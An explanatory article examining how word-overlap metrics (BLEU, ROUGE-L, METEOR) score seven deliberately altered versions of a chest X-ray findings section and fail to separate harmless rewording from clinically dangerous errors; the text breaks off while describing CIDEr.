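# Why BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr do not measure clinical correctness in generated image descriptions

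## What counts as a clinical error in a generated report

Radiology report generation systems use machine learning to write a radiologist's report directly from a medical image, most often a chest X-ray. Researchers score the text with four metrics borrowed from other fields: BLEU and METEOR from machine translation, ROUGE from automatic summarization, and CIDEr from image captioning. These are called word-overlap metrics because each score rises as the generated text shares more words or phrases with a text written by a person. Papers on medical images still report them widely. But the doctor who receives a report needs correct facts about the patient, and a generated report can share nearly all its words with the radiologist's version and still get the one fact that matters wrong.

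The problem now reaches beyond research papers. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, software that drafts preliminary report text from chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software that November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the regulator and a faster review, but not permission to sell the product.

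### From image to report

A radiologist writes a report for the doctor who ordered the exam. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* sets out a report format that includes findings and an impression. The findings section describes what the image shows. The impression, or conclusion, interprets the findings by giving a diagnosis where possible, a list of possible diagnoses where not, and any follow-up exam the radiologist suggests. Very short reports can omit the impression. Radiologists should also compare the image with relevant earlier exams and answer any question the ordering doctor asked.

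Much of a normal report lists what is absent, and these negative statements count as findings. According to the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010), if the doctor wanted to rule out a pneumothorax (air around the lung), the radiologist should write "there is no evidence of pneumothorax". *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) defines a finding as a single clinical observation, the smallest unit of a report that can have a clinical consequence. Its two examples are "small left pleural effusion" and "no pneumothorax".

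Most systems that write such reports have two parts (Tran, Pal and colleagues, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, 2026). An image encoder cuts the X-ray into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers. A text decoder then produces the report one word or word fragment at a time, based on those numbers and the text so far. Developers train the system on large collections of images with their original reports, adjusting it until it predicts the radiologist's next word well. This trains the system to match the radiologist's wording, so it learns the facts only as far as the wording conveys them, unless the developers add a separate reward for factual agreement, as those of a 2021 system called M2 Transformer did. Some systems, such as CXR-RePaiR, also from 2021, retrieve the best-fitting sentences from existing reports instead of writing new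 ones.

### One reference for each patient

Ideally a radiologist would check every generated report against the image, but this does not scale, as Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reporting Practice Matters*. They compared nine models on four datasets, the largest of which has a public test set of 10,000 exams, so a radiologist would have had to read up to 90,000 reports for that dataset alone. Researchers therefore use a program to compare each generated text (the candidate report) with the report a radiologist wrote about the same image (the reference report). Usually they compare only the findings sections. In September 2026 the public ranking ReXrank listed 29 models for findings alone and nine for findings and impression together.

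A generated report is normally compared with just one reference report because hospitals produce only one per exam. The public dataset MIMIC-CXR (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) contains 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 exams at a Boston hospital. Each exam comes with a single report, which a radiologist dictated during routine care and did not intend as an answer key.

Judging a generated report against a radiologist's reference report has some weaknesses. Two radiologists who see the same things may write different texts. Jeong and colleagues contrast a report that lists each normal finding with the summary "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality". The reference can also be wrong, because radiologists sometimes misread images and they dictate through voice recognition, which is not foolproof, according to the Canadian standard. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians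 and specialist foundation models* (2023), a study of the report-writing model Flamingo-CXR, had other radiologists review the original reports as well, to document human mistakes. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing the two texts cannot reveal an abnormality that both leave out. It adds that in the clinic, no reference exists yet when the draft's quality matters most.

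Strictly, an "error" in this kind of evaluation is a clinical disagreement with the reference. It is usually, but not always, also an error about the patient.

### Shared words and shared findings

The word-overlap metrics rest on two fractions, precision and recall, and on a unit called the n-gram, which is a run of n consecutive words. Two short lines are enough to show all three (edema here is fluid in the lung tissue):

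> Reference: mild edema in both lungs
>
> Candidate: mild edema in the left lung

For single words (n = 1), the six-word candidate and the five-word reference share "mild", "edema" and "in". The words "lung" and "lungs" do not match because the comparison is exact. Precision is the shared fraction of the candidate, 3/6, and recall is the shared fraction of the reference, 3/5. For word pairs (n = 2), the candidate has five and the reference has four, and they share "mild edema" and "edema in". Precision falls to 2/5 and recall to 2/4.

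Precision and recall can also be computed over findings. If the reference contains five findings and the candidate three, two of which match, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/5. These numbers have a direct clinical meaning, because omitting a finding lowers recall and inventing one lowers precision. Precision and recall over words don't have this meaning. In the two lines above, the candidate puts the edema in one lung when it was in both, and the word scores of 3/6 and 3/5 don't reveal that clinically relevant error.

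Counting findings requires a rule for normal statements, because radiologists differ in how many they write down. Corbière and colleagues treat any finding the reference omits as absent from the patient. If the reference doesn't mention ribs, a candidate that adds "rib fracture" makes an error, but one that adds "no rib fracture" does not. Omitting a routine normal statement is not an error either, but omitting "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error when the doctor ordered the scan to look for a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung's arteries). Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, ignore normal findings altogether, arguing that they mostly reflect a radiologist's style. This rule is simpler, but it cannot catch the missing "no pulmonary embolism".

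### The six error types

Researchers mostly sort errors by a list from Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, who had six radiologists mark candidate reports against references. It has six types:

| Error type | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | nothing about the ribs | rib fracture |
| Omission | small effusion | nothing about an effusion |
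| Wrong location | rib fractures on the left | rib fractures on the right |
| Wrong severity | mildly enlarged heart | severely enlarged heart |
| Comparison that was never made | edema | edema, less than on the last exam |
| Omitted comparison | edema, worse than on the last exam | edema |

The last four rows show attribute errors, in which the candidate includes the finding but misstates or omits its side, location, severity or change over time.

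The fifth type of error, comparing the image with one the system never received, can come from the training data. The radiologists who wrote those reports had the earlier exams on screen, and a system that learns their phrasing can also learn to write "unchanged from prior". *ReXErr-v1*, which describes a set of chest X-ray reports with planted errors, rates references to nonexistent earlier exams as easier to detect than false findings and omissions, which it describes as much more problematic clinically and likely to go unnoticed.

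The same six error types appear in the instructions for LLM judges, large language models that find and grade the errors in a candidate report. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reprints the prompt for one of them, GREEN, which lists all six in the original order. The list has no category for some errors, such as wrong measurements, and later metrics use more detailed lists.

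When a candidate report contradicts the reference about whether a finding is present, Corbière and colleagues count one error. For example, if the reference has "no pulmonary edema" and the candidate has "moderate pulmonary edema", they do not count an omitted negative and a false finding separately. This seems right, since a radiologist correcting the draft would make one correction.

### Significant and insignificant errors

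The six types describe what went wrong but not how serious it is, so Yu and colleagues' radiologists counted clinically significant and clinically insignificant errors separately within each type. An error is clinically significant if it could change the patient's treatment or follow-up. Similarly, *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) defines significant errors as those that distort clinical decisions, and insignificant ones as matters of style, small changes of wording or harmless deviations.

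*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of clinically significant and insignificant errors. If the reference report describes a 3-cm mass and the generated report an 8-cm mass, the error is significant, because doctors use size to stage a tumor and decide how to manage it. Writing "a 3-cm lesion" instead of "a 3-cm mass" is insignificant, because "lesion" is vaguer but wouldn't change what the doctor does next.

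The type of an error does not determine whether it is clinically significant. Baharoon and colleagues treat "large" for "small" as significant and "tiny" for "small" as negligible, though both are errors of severity. Naming the wrong lung is significant, but giving a slightly different position within the same lobe is not. For a lung nodule (a small round spot) under 6 mm, they count a measurement discrepancy of more than 2 mm as significant, and for nodules of 6 mm or larger, the discrepancy must exceed 4 mm. They also take the patient's age into account. They consider calcium in the wall of the aorta an expected finding at 75 but possibly a reason to act at 25, so omitting it from a report is harmless for the older patient but perhaps not for the younger one.

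Radiologists do not always agree with experimenters about which errors are significant. Corbière and colleagues had a language model plant errors in CT reports, all intended to be significant, and then asked radiologists to mark errors in the reports without knowing what had been planted. The radiologists marked 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them significant. Some of the marked errors were presumably not planted, so the figure does not measure how often a planted error turned out not to be significant, but it is a good reason not to trust a "significant" label that no clinician has checked.

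### One report and seven altered versions

A small example makes it possible to check claims about the metrics by hand. The reference is a findings section of twelve words, with the punctuation left out and slashes to separate the four statements:

> heart size is normal / no pneumothorax / lungs are clear / small left effusion

An effusion, here a pleural effusion, is fluid that has collected in the thin space between the lung and the chest wall. A pneumothorax is air in that same space. The air breaks the suction that holds the lung open against the chest wall, so the lung partly or completely collapses. Some small pneumothoraces heal without treatment, but a large one can be an emergency and is usually treated by putting a needle or tube through the chest wall to let the air out.

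The reference therefore describes a nearly normal chest with one abnormality, the fluid on the left. Each of the seven candidates changes it in one known way:

| Version | Candidate text | Words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small left effusion / lungs are clear / no pneumothorax / heart size is normal | 12 | same statements in reverse order |
| 2 | heart size is normal / no pneumothorax / lungs are clear / tiny left effusion | 12 | "tiny" for "small" |
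| 3 | heart size is normal / no pneumothorax / lungs are clear / small right effusion | 12 | wrong side |
| 4 | heart size is normal / no pneumothorax / lungs are clear | 9 | omission |
| 5 | heart size is normal / no pneumothorax / lungs are clear / small left effusion / acute right rib fracture | 16 | false finding |
| 6 | heart size is normal / no pneumothorax / lungs are clear / acute rib fracture | 12 | omission and false finding |
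| 7 | heart size is normal / large pneumothorax / lungs are clear / small left effusion | 12 | false pneumothorax |

A radiologist would accept versions 1 and 2. Li and colleagues class reordered findings as harmless variation in style, and Baharoon and colleagues call the difference between "tiny" and "small" negligible.

The other five contain real errors. Version 3 puts the fluid on the wrong side of the chest, which could misdirect anyone who plans to drain it and will at least confuse whoever compares the next X-ray with this one. Version 4 drops the only abnormal finding, so the report describes a normal chest. The harm depends on the patient, since a small effusion can be a trivial remnant of an earlier problem or the first sign of something serious. Version 5 keeps everything the radiologist wrote but adds an injury the patient does not have, which may lead to pain treatment, extra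 imaging and questions about a fall. Version 6 omits the effusion and adds a fracture. It doesn't give the fracture's side, only so that the text stays at twelve words and a change in length cannot explain a change in score.

Version 7 is the most dangerous. The American College of Radiology lists pneumothorax among the findings that may call for immediate or urgent intervention, so radiologists often phone the treating doctor about one without waiting for the written report. A doctor who believed version 7 might put a chest tube in a patient who does not need one. The opposite swap, "no" where the radiologist wrote "large", would hide an emergency. Either swap changes only one word of the reference, whereas the harmless version 1 moves all four statements.

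## Computing BLEU and ROUGE on a medical report

BLEU and ROUGE need little more than counting, so the scores of the seven altered reports can be worked out by hand. Both metrics were designed for news, and neither distinguishes a harmless wording change from a dangerous one.

### Scores for translated and summarized news

*BLEU* (2002), by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM, introduced the metric of the same name, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", as a substitute for human judges when someone needs quick or frequent checks. Developers of translation software wanted to know every day whether their latest change had helped, and human judges were too slow and expensive for that. The group tested BLEU on 500 sentences from 40 news stories, which three commercial programs and two people had translated from Chinese into English. Ten native speakers of English and ten native speakers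 of Chinese rated a sample of the translations from 1 to 5. Across the five translators, BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers, out of a perfect 1. These correlations are high, but each rests on only five points, which range from weak software to a competent human.

Chin-Yew Lin followed with *ROUGE* (2004), a family of scores for automatic summaries. Lin tested them on three years of data from a US government summarization contest, in which people had judged how much of a reference summary's content each machine summary of news articles covered. Several variants, including ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, correlated well with those judgments for summaries of a single article, and less well for summaries of many articles.

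Neither the BLEU paper nor the ROUGE paper tested medical text or claimed that its score could check facts. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) notes that neither calculation uses the image. A program that computes BLEU or ROUGE for a chest X-ray report needs only the generated report and a reference report.

### BLEU, step by step

BLEU modifies n-gram precision by clipping, which credits a word only as often as it occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues illustrate this with a useless translation that consists of "the" seven times. The reference is "The cat is on the mat", so every word of the translation occurs in it and plain precision is 7/7. The reference contains "the" only twice, so clipping lowers precision to 2/7.

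BLEU-4, the usual version, combines the clipped precisions for single words (p1), pairs (p2), runs of three (p3) and runs of four (p4). It multiplies them and takes the fourth root, which gives their geometric mean:

> BLEU-4 = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a program could score well by writing only the few words most likely to match the reference. For a candidate of c words and a reference of r words, BP is 1 if c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r. It partly makes up for BLEU's lack of recall, but it depends only on length, so it is the same whichever words are missing.

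Version 3 of the example report has "right" where the reference has "left", the eleventh of twelve words:

| n | n-grams in the candidate | Not in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | "right" | 11/12 |
| 2 | 11 | "small right", "right effusion" | 9/11 |
| 3 | 10 | "clear small right", "small right effusion" | 8/10 |
| 4 | 9 | "are clear small right", "clear small right effusion" | 7/9 |

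The four precisions multiply to 0.467, and the fourth root of that is 0.827. The texts are equally long, so the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU-4 is 0.827.

### ROUGE, step by step

Lin originally defined ROUGE-N as n-gram recall. For version 3, ROUGE-1 is 11/12 and ROUGE-2 is 9/11. These equal the BLEU precisions because the two texts have the same length.

Papers on radiology reports more often use ROUGE-L, which replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS). This is the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. For version 3 it is the whole reference without "left", which is eleven words. Dividing the LCS by the candidate's length gives a precision P, and dividing it by the reference's length gives a recall R. An F-score then combines the two:

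> F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (R + β² × P)

A larger β gives recall more weight. At β = 1, precision and recall count equally and the score is called F1. Version 3's precision and recall are both 11/12, so its ROUGE-L is 0.917 for any β.

### Scores of the seven versions

| Version | Change | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same statements in reverse order | 0.424 | 0.333 |
| 2 | "tiny" for "small" | 0.769 | 0.917 |
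| 3 | wrong side | 0.827 | 0.917 |
| 4 | omission | 0.717 | 0.857 |
| 5 | false finding | 0.722 | 0.857 |
| 6 | omission and false finding | 0.710 | 0.750 |
| 7 | false pneumothorax | 0.735 | 0.917 |

The correct report with its statements in reverse order scores lowest on both metrics by a wide margin. Reversing the statements breaks every n-gram that spanned two of them, and the only four-word match left is "heart size is normal". Those four words are also the longest common subsequence, so ROUGE-L is 4/12.

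The harmless "tiny", the wrong side and the false pneumothorax all score 0.917 on ROUGE-L. Each differs from the reference in one word of twelve, and the calculation uses no other information about that word.

BLEU-4 does score those three differently, but only because the changed words are in different positions. Version 7 changes the fifth word, which belongs to four 4-grams. "Small" is the tenth word and belongs to three, and "left" is the eleventh and belongs to two. So the report with the wrong side scores higher than the one with the harmless synonym only because "left" is closer to the end. Changing the last word lowers the score even less. A report that ended in "small left nodule" instead of "small left effusion" would score 0.904, although it replaces a little fluid with a possible tumor.

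The omission and the false finding end up almost level, at 0.717 and 0.722, and on ROUGE-L they are exactly level.

### Settings that change the score

Two groups can run BLEU on identical reports and publish different numbers, because the name covers many settings.

The ranking of the reports depends on the n in BLEU-n. BLEU-1 uses only single words, BLEU-2 adds pairs, and so on. Version 1, the reordered report, scores 1.000 on BLEU-1, 0.853 on BLEU-2, 0.663 on BLEU-3 and 0.424 on BLEU-4, while version 3 falls only from 0.917 to 0.827. Version 1 is the best of the seven on BLEU-1 and the worst on BLEU-4. BLEU-1 is not the better choice, though, because it ignores word order. If "effusion" and "pneumothorax" are swapped, the report reads "no effusion" and "small left pneumothorax", and BLEU-1 is still 1.000.

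The choice of n also affects how well BLEU agrees with radiologists. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) compared metrics with radiologists' error counts for 100 pairs of reports, and the rank correlation was 0.292 for BLEU-2 but 0.108 for BLEU-4. Yet developers use different values of n. In the review by Tran and colleagues, RadFM's developers used only BLEU-1 and M2 Transformer's used only BLEU-4, so the two systems have no BLEU score in common.

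Even "BLEU-4" is ambiguous. It can mean the cumulative score, which averages in the precision for shorter runs of words, or the precision for runs of four words alone, which some programs can also output. *Knowledge Graph Construction and Its Application in Automatic Radiology Report Generation* (2022) lists both for 170 descriptions of the pancreas, with a cumulative score of 0.361 and a score of 0.284 for the 4-grams alone.

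BLEU also depends on how the program averages over reports. Papineni and colleagues defined it for a whole test set, or corpus. Their method adds up the matching n-grams of all candidates, divides by the total number of n-grams, and takes the geometric mean only at the end. Some programs instead score each report separately and average the scores. If the seven versions were seven patients' reports, each with the same reference, corpus BLEU-4 would be 0.745 and the average of the separate scores would be 0.701.

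Corpus scoring also removes the brevity penalty in this example. Version 4 is three words shorter than its reference and version 5 is four words longer, so the seven candidates together have 85 words, one more than the references. The words added by one patient's invented rib fracture offset those lost with another patient's missing effusion. Papineni and colleagues pooled the lengths on purpose, to leave translators some freedom in individual sentences. That is sensible for a news story, where one sentence can include what another left out, but not for reports on different patients.

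When reports are scored one at a time, a candidate that shares no run of four words with its reference has a p4 of zero, which makes its BLEU-4 zero. This happens with the two lines about edema in the previous section ("mild edema in both lungs" and "mild edema in the left lung"). Researchers avoid it with smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small number, but the score depends on the method. Exponential smoothing counts the missing match as half a match, which gives 0.302. Another common method adds one to the numerator and denominator of every fraction from p2 on, which gives 0.398.

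The scores also depend on tokenization, the rule for cutting text into words. The example report has no punctuation, but real reports do, and a program may delete the full stops, leave them attached to the words before them or count each one as a separate word. When full stops count as separate words, version 1's BLEU-4 score rises from 0.424 to 0.745, because the full stops give the rearranged statements more runs in common with the reference. It then scores slightly above versions 4, 5 and 6 (0.717, 0.743 and 0.737), but only 0.002 above version 5, which contains an invented fracture. Its ROUGE-L score rises only to 0.375 and is still the lowest of the seven.

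Lowercasing raises BLEU because "Lungs" at the start of one sentence then matches "lungs" in the middle of another. Tanida, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on their own system in *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation*. Lowercasing the reference reports raised its BLEU-1 from 0.373 to 0.400 and its BLEU-4 from 0.126 to 0.135. Its METEOR score stayed the same because METEOR ignores case. The best competing BLEU-4 in their comparison was 0.124, from a paper that had processed its references further, most likely including lowercasing. Lowercasing therefore changed their BLEU-4 by 0.009, more than four times the 0.002 gap between their original score and the competitor's. For another competitor, Tanida and colleagues found neither a description of the processing nor any code, so they inferred the lowercasing from the sample reports printed in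 its paper.

ROUGE scores also depend on the options chosen. According to *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005), early versions of the software gave only recall. That was enough for the summarization contest, which limited the length of summaries, so nobody could raise recall by writing more. Radiology reports have no such limit. Version 5 contains every word of the reference, so its ROUGE-L recall is 1.000 despite the invented fracture. Later versions of the software add precision and an F-score that weights precision and recall equally by default. The evaluation code for COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, sets β to 1.2, which favors recall. With that β, the F-score of version 4, which has the omission, falls from 0.857 to 0.836, and the F-score of version 5, which has the false finding, rises from 0.857 to 0.880.

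Lin's software can also reduce words to their stems, so that "lung" matches "lungs", and delete stopwords, which are very common words such as "is" and "are". Both options are off by default. Lin reported in 2004 that deleting stopwords usually brought ROUGE closer to human judgments of news summaries. Deleting them from radiology reports would be a serious mistake, because most English stopword lists include "no". Without "is", "are" and "no", the reference has nine words left. All nine appear in the same order in version 7, so that report gets a perfect ROUGE-L recall despite its false large pneumothorax.

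### Attempts to standardize the settings

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem first. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of one translation system after preparing the text in several common ways. The BLEU score for German to English varied by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the average variation across twelve language pairs was about one point. Post noted that such differences were often larger than the improvements reported in papers. Post also checked seven influential papers and often could not tell which settings had been used.

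Post's answer was a program called SacreBLEU. It downloads the standard references itself, so users never handle them, and applies its own tokenization. It also prints a short code that records the tokenization, smoothing, treatment of upper and lower case, and number of references, which users can copy into their papers.

In radiology, the closest thing to a shared program is RadEval, an open-source package that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built to compute BLEU, ROUGE and a range of clinical metrics. They were mainly concerned with the clinical metrics, which different groups have implemented differently, but a common program helps with the older scores too. RadEval also includes significance tests, which estimate whether a difference between two systems is larger than chance would produce. However, the paper's results table has a column labelled only "BLEU", which leaves out the maximum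 n-gram length used.

In that table, six systems score between 3.0 and 5.9 out of 100 on BLEU and between 18.5 and 25.7 on ROUGE-L for findings sections from MIMIC-CXR. The example report's scores are far higher because its versions are edited copies of the reference, whereas a real system writes its text from the image and rarely produces the same four words in a row as the radiologist. Tanida and colleagues' table, also for MIMIC-CXR, has BLEU-4 scores equivalent to 10.3 to 12.6 out of 100 for systems from 2020 to 2023. The two papers used different test reports and processed the text differently, so these scores don't show that the older systems were twice as good.

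Researchers still use the old scores. *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images* (2026) uses RadEval for its clinical metrics but also reports BLEU-1, BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L, and warns that these often fail to capture medical correctness.

### BLEU with one reference for each image

One could object that single twelve-word reports are an unfair test of BLEU. Papineni and colleagues wrote that its strength was averaging out errors in judging individual sentences over a whole test set, and they did not expect it to match human judgments of each sentence. They also preferred several references for each text, since a sentence can be translated well in many ways. One of their human translators scored 0.257 against two references and 0.347 against four. In a similar example from Post, the same English-to-Finnish output scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

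Radiology datasets normally have one reference for each exam, but this alone does not refute the defense. Papineni and colleagues tested that case by randomly picking one of four reference translations for each news story, and BLEU still ranked the five translators in the same order. They concluded that a large test set with single references would do, as long as the references did not all come from the same translator. MIMIC-CXR has more than 200,000 exams from a busy hospital, so it presumably meets that condition.

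Adding more references would raise the BLEU scores of correct reports but would not lower the scores of wrong ones. If a second radiologist had described the same X-ray in reverse order, version 1 would match that reference exactly, and its BLEU-4 would rise from 0.424 to 1.000. With a third reference that had "tiny" for "small", version 2 would also score 1.000. Version 3, which puts the effusion on the wrong side, would stay at 0.827 because no correct reference contains "small right effusion".

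Results on everyday photographs also suggest that extra references are not enough when a metric has to score single texts. In the Flickr8k-Expert dataset, each photo has five reference captions, and people rated individual captions. Sarto and colleagues report the agreement between these ratings and the metrics as Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.308 for BLEU-4 and 0.323 for ROUGE.

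Averaging over thousands of reports, the better half of the defense, cancels errors that go either way but not errors that always go the same way. It cancels the points a good report loses because the radiologist who wrote the reference preferred "tiny", for example. If two systems make similar kinds of mistakes and one writes much more like a radiologist, corpus BLEU will probably rank them correctly. But BLEU's small penalty for a wrong side is the same for every patient, so averaging does not correct it. If every patient in a test set had the example report as the reference, a system that copied it for nine patients in ten and put the effusion on the wrong side for the tenth would have a corpus BLEU-4 of 0.983. A system that got every finding right but always wrote the statements in reverse order would score 0.424.

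## Computing METEOR and CIDEr on a medical report

BLEU and ROUGE-L both give the lowest rank among the seven versions to the correct report in reverse order. They also give every word the same weight. METEOR, at least in its original form, fixes the ranking problem. CIDEr addresses the weighting problem by giving rare words more weight, but rare words in a radiology report are often unimportant.

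### How METEOR matches words

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix several weaknesses of BLEU as a score for machine translation. They criticized BLEU for ignoring recall, giving a score of zero to texts that share no run of four words with the reference, measuring word order only indirectly through longer n-grams, and counting matches without deciding which word corresponds to which.

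METEOR starts by aligning the candidate with the reference, pairing each candidate word with at most one reference word. It pairs identical words first, then words with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer", and finally synonyms, which it takes from WordNet, a database of general English. If several alignments match the same number of words, METEOR uses the one that best preserves word order.

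METEOR then combines precision P and recall R, both counted over the matched words, in a mean that gives recall nine times the weight of precision:

> Fmean = 10 × P × R / (R + 9 × P)

Word order enters through chunks. A chunk is a run of matched words that stand side by side, in the same order, in both texts. Fewer chunks mean that the candidate keeps more of the reference's phrasing:

> Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³
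>
> METEOR = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

In the two lines about edema ("mild edema in both lungs" and "mild edema in the left lung"), the stemmer pairs "lung" with "lungs", so there are four matches in two chunks. P is 4/6, R is 4/5, Fmean is 0.784 and the penalty is 0.0625, which gives a METEOR of 0.735.

These are the scores of the seven versions:

| Version | Change | P | R | Chunks | METEOR (2005) |
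|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same statements in reverse order | 12/12 | 12/12 | 4 | 0.981 |
| 2 | "tiny" for "small" | 11/12 | 11/12 | 2 | 0.914 |
| 3 | wrong side | 11/12 | 11/12 | 2 | 0.914 |
| 4 | omission | 9/9 | 9/12 | 1 | 0.769 |
| 5 | false finding | 12/16 | 12/12 | 1 | 0.967 |
| 6 | omission and false finding | 9/12 | 9/12 | 1 | 0.749 |
| 7 | false pneumothorax | 11/12 | 11/12 | 2 | 0.914 |

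METEOR rightly gives version 1, a correct report, the highest score of the seven. Its twelve matches fall into four chunks, which lowers the score by less than 2%.

But METEOR is equally tolerant of dangerous rearrangements. The report with "effusion" and "pneumothorax" swapped, which had a perfect BLEU-1, also scores 0.981 because all twelve words match, again in four chunks.

The harmless "tiny", the wrong side and the false pneumothorax tie on METEOR, as they did on ROUGE-L. Version 5, with its invented rib fracture, comes second at 0.967, because extra words lower only precision, and METEOR gives precision little weight. Banerjee and Lavie had a good reason to favor recall. For seven systems that translated Chinese into English, recall alone had a correlation of 0.941 with human ratings, compared with 0.752 for precision alone, 0.817 for BLEU and 0.964 for the full METEOR. A translation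 that skips part of a sentence loses meaning, while a few extra words seldom do much harm. In a radiology report, though, the extra words may describe a fracture the patient doesn't have.

Those correlations compare whole systems, but a doctor acts on single reports. For single sentences, METEOR's average correlation with the ratings was 0.331 on the Chinese data and 0.347 on a similar Arabic set.

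### Synonyms from a general dictionary

Papers on radiology reports usually cite synonym matching as METEOR's advantage over BLEU. *RaTEScore* (2024), which introduces a competing metric, describes METEOR as considering "synonyms through Word-Net". *A survey on automatic generation of medical imaging reports* (Pang, Li and Zhao, 2023) says METEOR captures similarity of meaning as well as wording. Both descriptions are accurate for general English, but WordNet covers medicine much less thoroughly.

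Bodenreider's *Comparing terms, concepts and semantic classes* reports a comparison of WordNet with the UMLS, a medical vocabulary of about 800,000 concepts maintained by the US National Library of Medicine. Only 2% of the UMLS's specialized concepts were in WordNet, while 83% of WordNet's were in the UMLS. *Mapping the UMLS Semantic Network into General Ontologies* reports that the 2% is for health disorders and calls WordNet a source of lay knowledge.

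That figure probably makes METEOR look worse than it is on chest X-ray reports, because they reuse a small set of common terms. *Towards new information resources for public health* (2006) notes that WordNet and the vocabulary of medicine already overlap considerably. But the 2005 version of METEOR can match synonyms only if WordNet lists them as synonyms and each is a single word. WordNet lists "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" as synonyms, but METEOR cannot match them because "enlarged heart" is two words.

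METEOR can also match words that are unrelated in a chest report. Its synonym pass accepts two words if any sense of one shares a WordNet synonym set with any sense of the other, a method Banerjee and Lavie call a "poor-man's synonymy detection algorithm". WordNet puts "effusion" in a set with "outburst" and "gush", meaning an unrestrained show of emotion, so "small left outburst" would score as well as an exact copy of the reference "small left effusion". A system is unlikely to write that, but "tiny left effusion" is an ordinary phrase, and it loses points because WordNet groups "tiny" with "diminutive" and "petite" but not with "small".

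### Later versions of METEOR

The general METEOR formula has adjustable settings for the weight of recall (α) and for the size (γ) and shape (β) of the word-order penalty.

> Fmean = P × R / (α × P + (1 − α) × R)
>
> Penalty = γ × (chunks / matches)^β

The 2005 values are α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, retuned them to fit human ratings of translations, and their best compromise between accuracy and fluency for English was 0.81, 0.83 and 0.28. The lower γ roughly halves the largest possible penalty, but the lower β greatly increases the penalty for mild scattering. Version 1, the correct report, falls from 0.981 to 0.89 and no longer ranks first, since version 5, with the invented fracture, scores 0.91.

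*Meteor 1.3* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) also refined the matching. METEOR already had a table of English paraphrases, which lets a phrase match a phrase, and the new version removed the less reliable entries, leaving about 5.3 million pairs. In its English settings, a shared stem or a paraphrase earns 0.6 and a synonym 0.8, against 1 for an identical word. The paraphrases come from translated texts, on the principle that two English phrases probably mean the same thing if they translate the same foreign phrase. The table could help match "tiny" with "small", but how far it helps with radiology depends on how much medical language those texts contain.

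They also gave function words, such as "is", a third of the weight of content words. A function word is any word that makes up at least one in a thousand words of a large general collection. That rule is sensible for news but less so for medical reports, because "no" is probably common enough to count as a function word.

Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*, describe version 1.5, which keeps the same English settings, with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.6. Four chunks among twelve matches now cost 48% of the score, up from 2% in 2005:

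- Version 1, the correct report in reverse order, scores 0.52.
- Version 3, with the wrong side, also scores 0.52.
- Version 5, with the invented fracture, scores 0.60.
- Version 7, with the false large pneumothorax, scores 0.55 if "no" counts as a function word.

The 2005 settings of METEOR give the reordered report a nearly perfect score, but version 1.5 does not. Many researchers use version 1.5 because the COCO evaluation code runs it, while NLTK, a popular Python library for processing text, defaults to the 2005 settings. If a paper reports only "METEOR", readers can't tell which version it used.

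Stopwords need as much care here as in ROUGE. Banerjee and Lavie skipped them when matching identical words in their experiments, but the table above includes them.

### CIDEr and fifty captions for each picture

CIDEr (consensus-based image description evaluation) is the only one of the four metrics designed for image descriptions. It is meant to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people would write about a picture. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) kept this separate from how good the caption is, because "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like".

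Estimating how most people would describe a picture requires many captions of it, and existing collections had at most five per picture. Vedantam and colleagues therefore collected 50 captions by different writers for each of 1,000 photographs and 500 clip-art scenes. They asked the writers for descriptions that other people would also be likely to give. To compare two candidate captions, they showed online workers one of the collected captions, asked which candidate was more similar to it, and repeated the question with the other captions. They counted the candidate chosen more often as closer to the consensus.

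With 48 reference captions per picture, CIDEr gave the higher score to the caption the workers preferred in 84% of the pairs in each collection. With the five references that were usual at the time, BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 did so for 76% and 74% of the pairs on the photographs.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Reduce all words to their stems and list the n-grams of one to four words in the candidate and in each reference.
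2. Give each n-gram a TF-IDF weight. TF, the term frequency, is its share of the n-grams in that text. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is the natural logarithm of the number of images divided by the number of images whose references contain the n-gram. The weight is TF × IDF.
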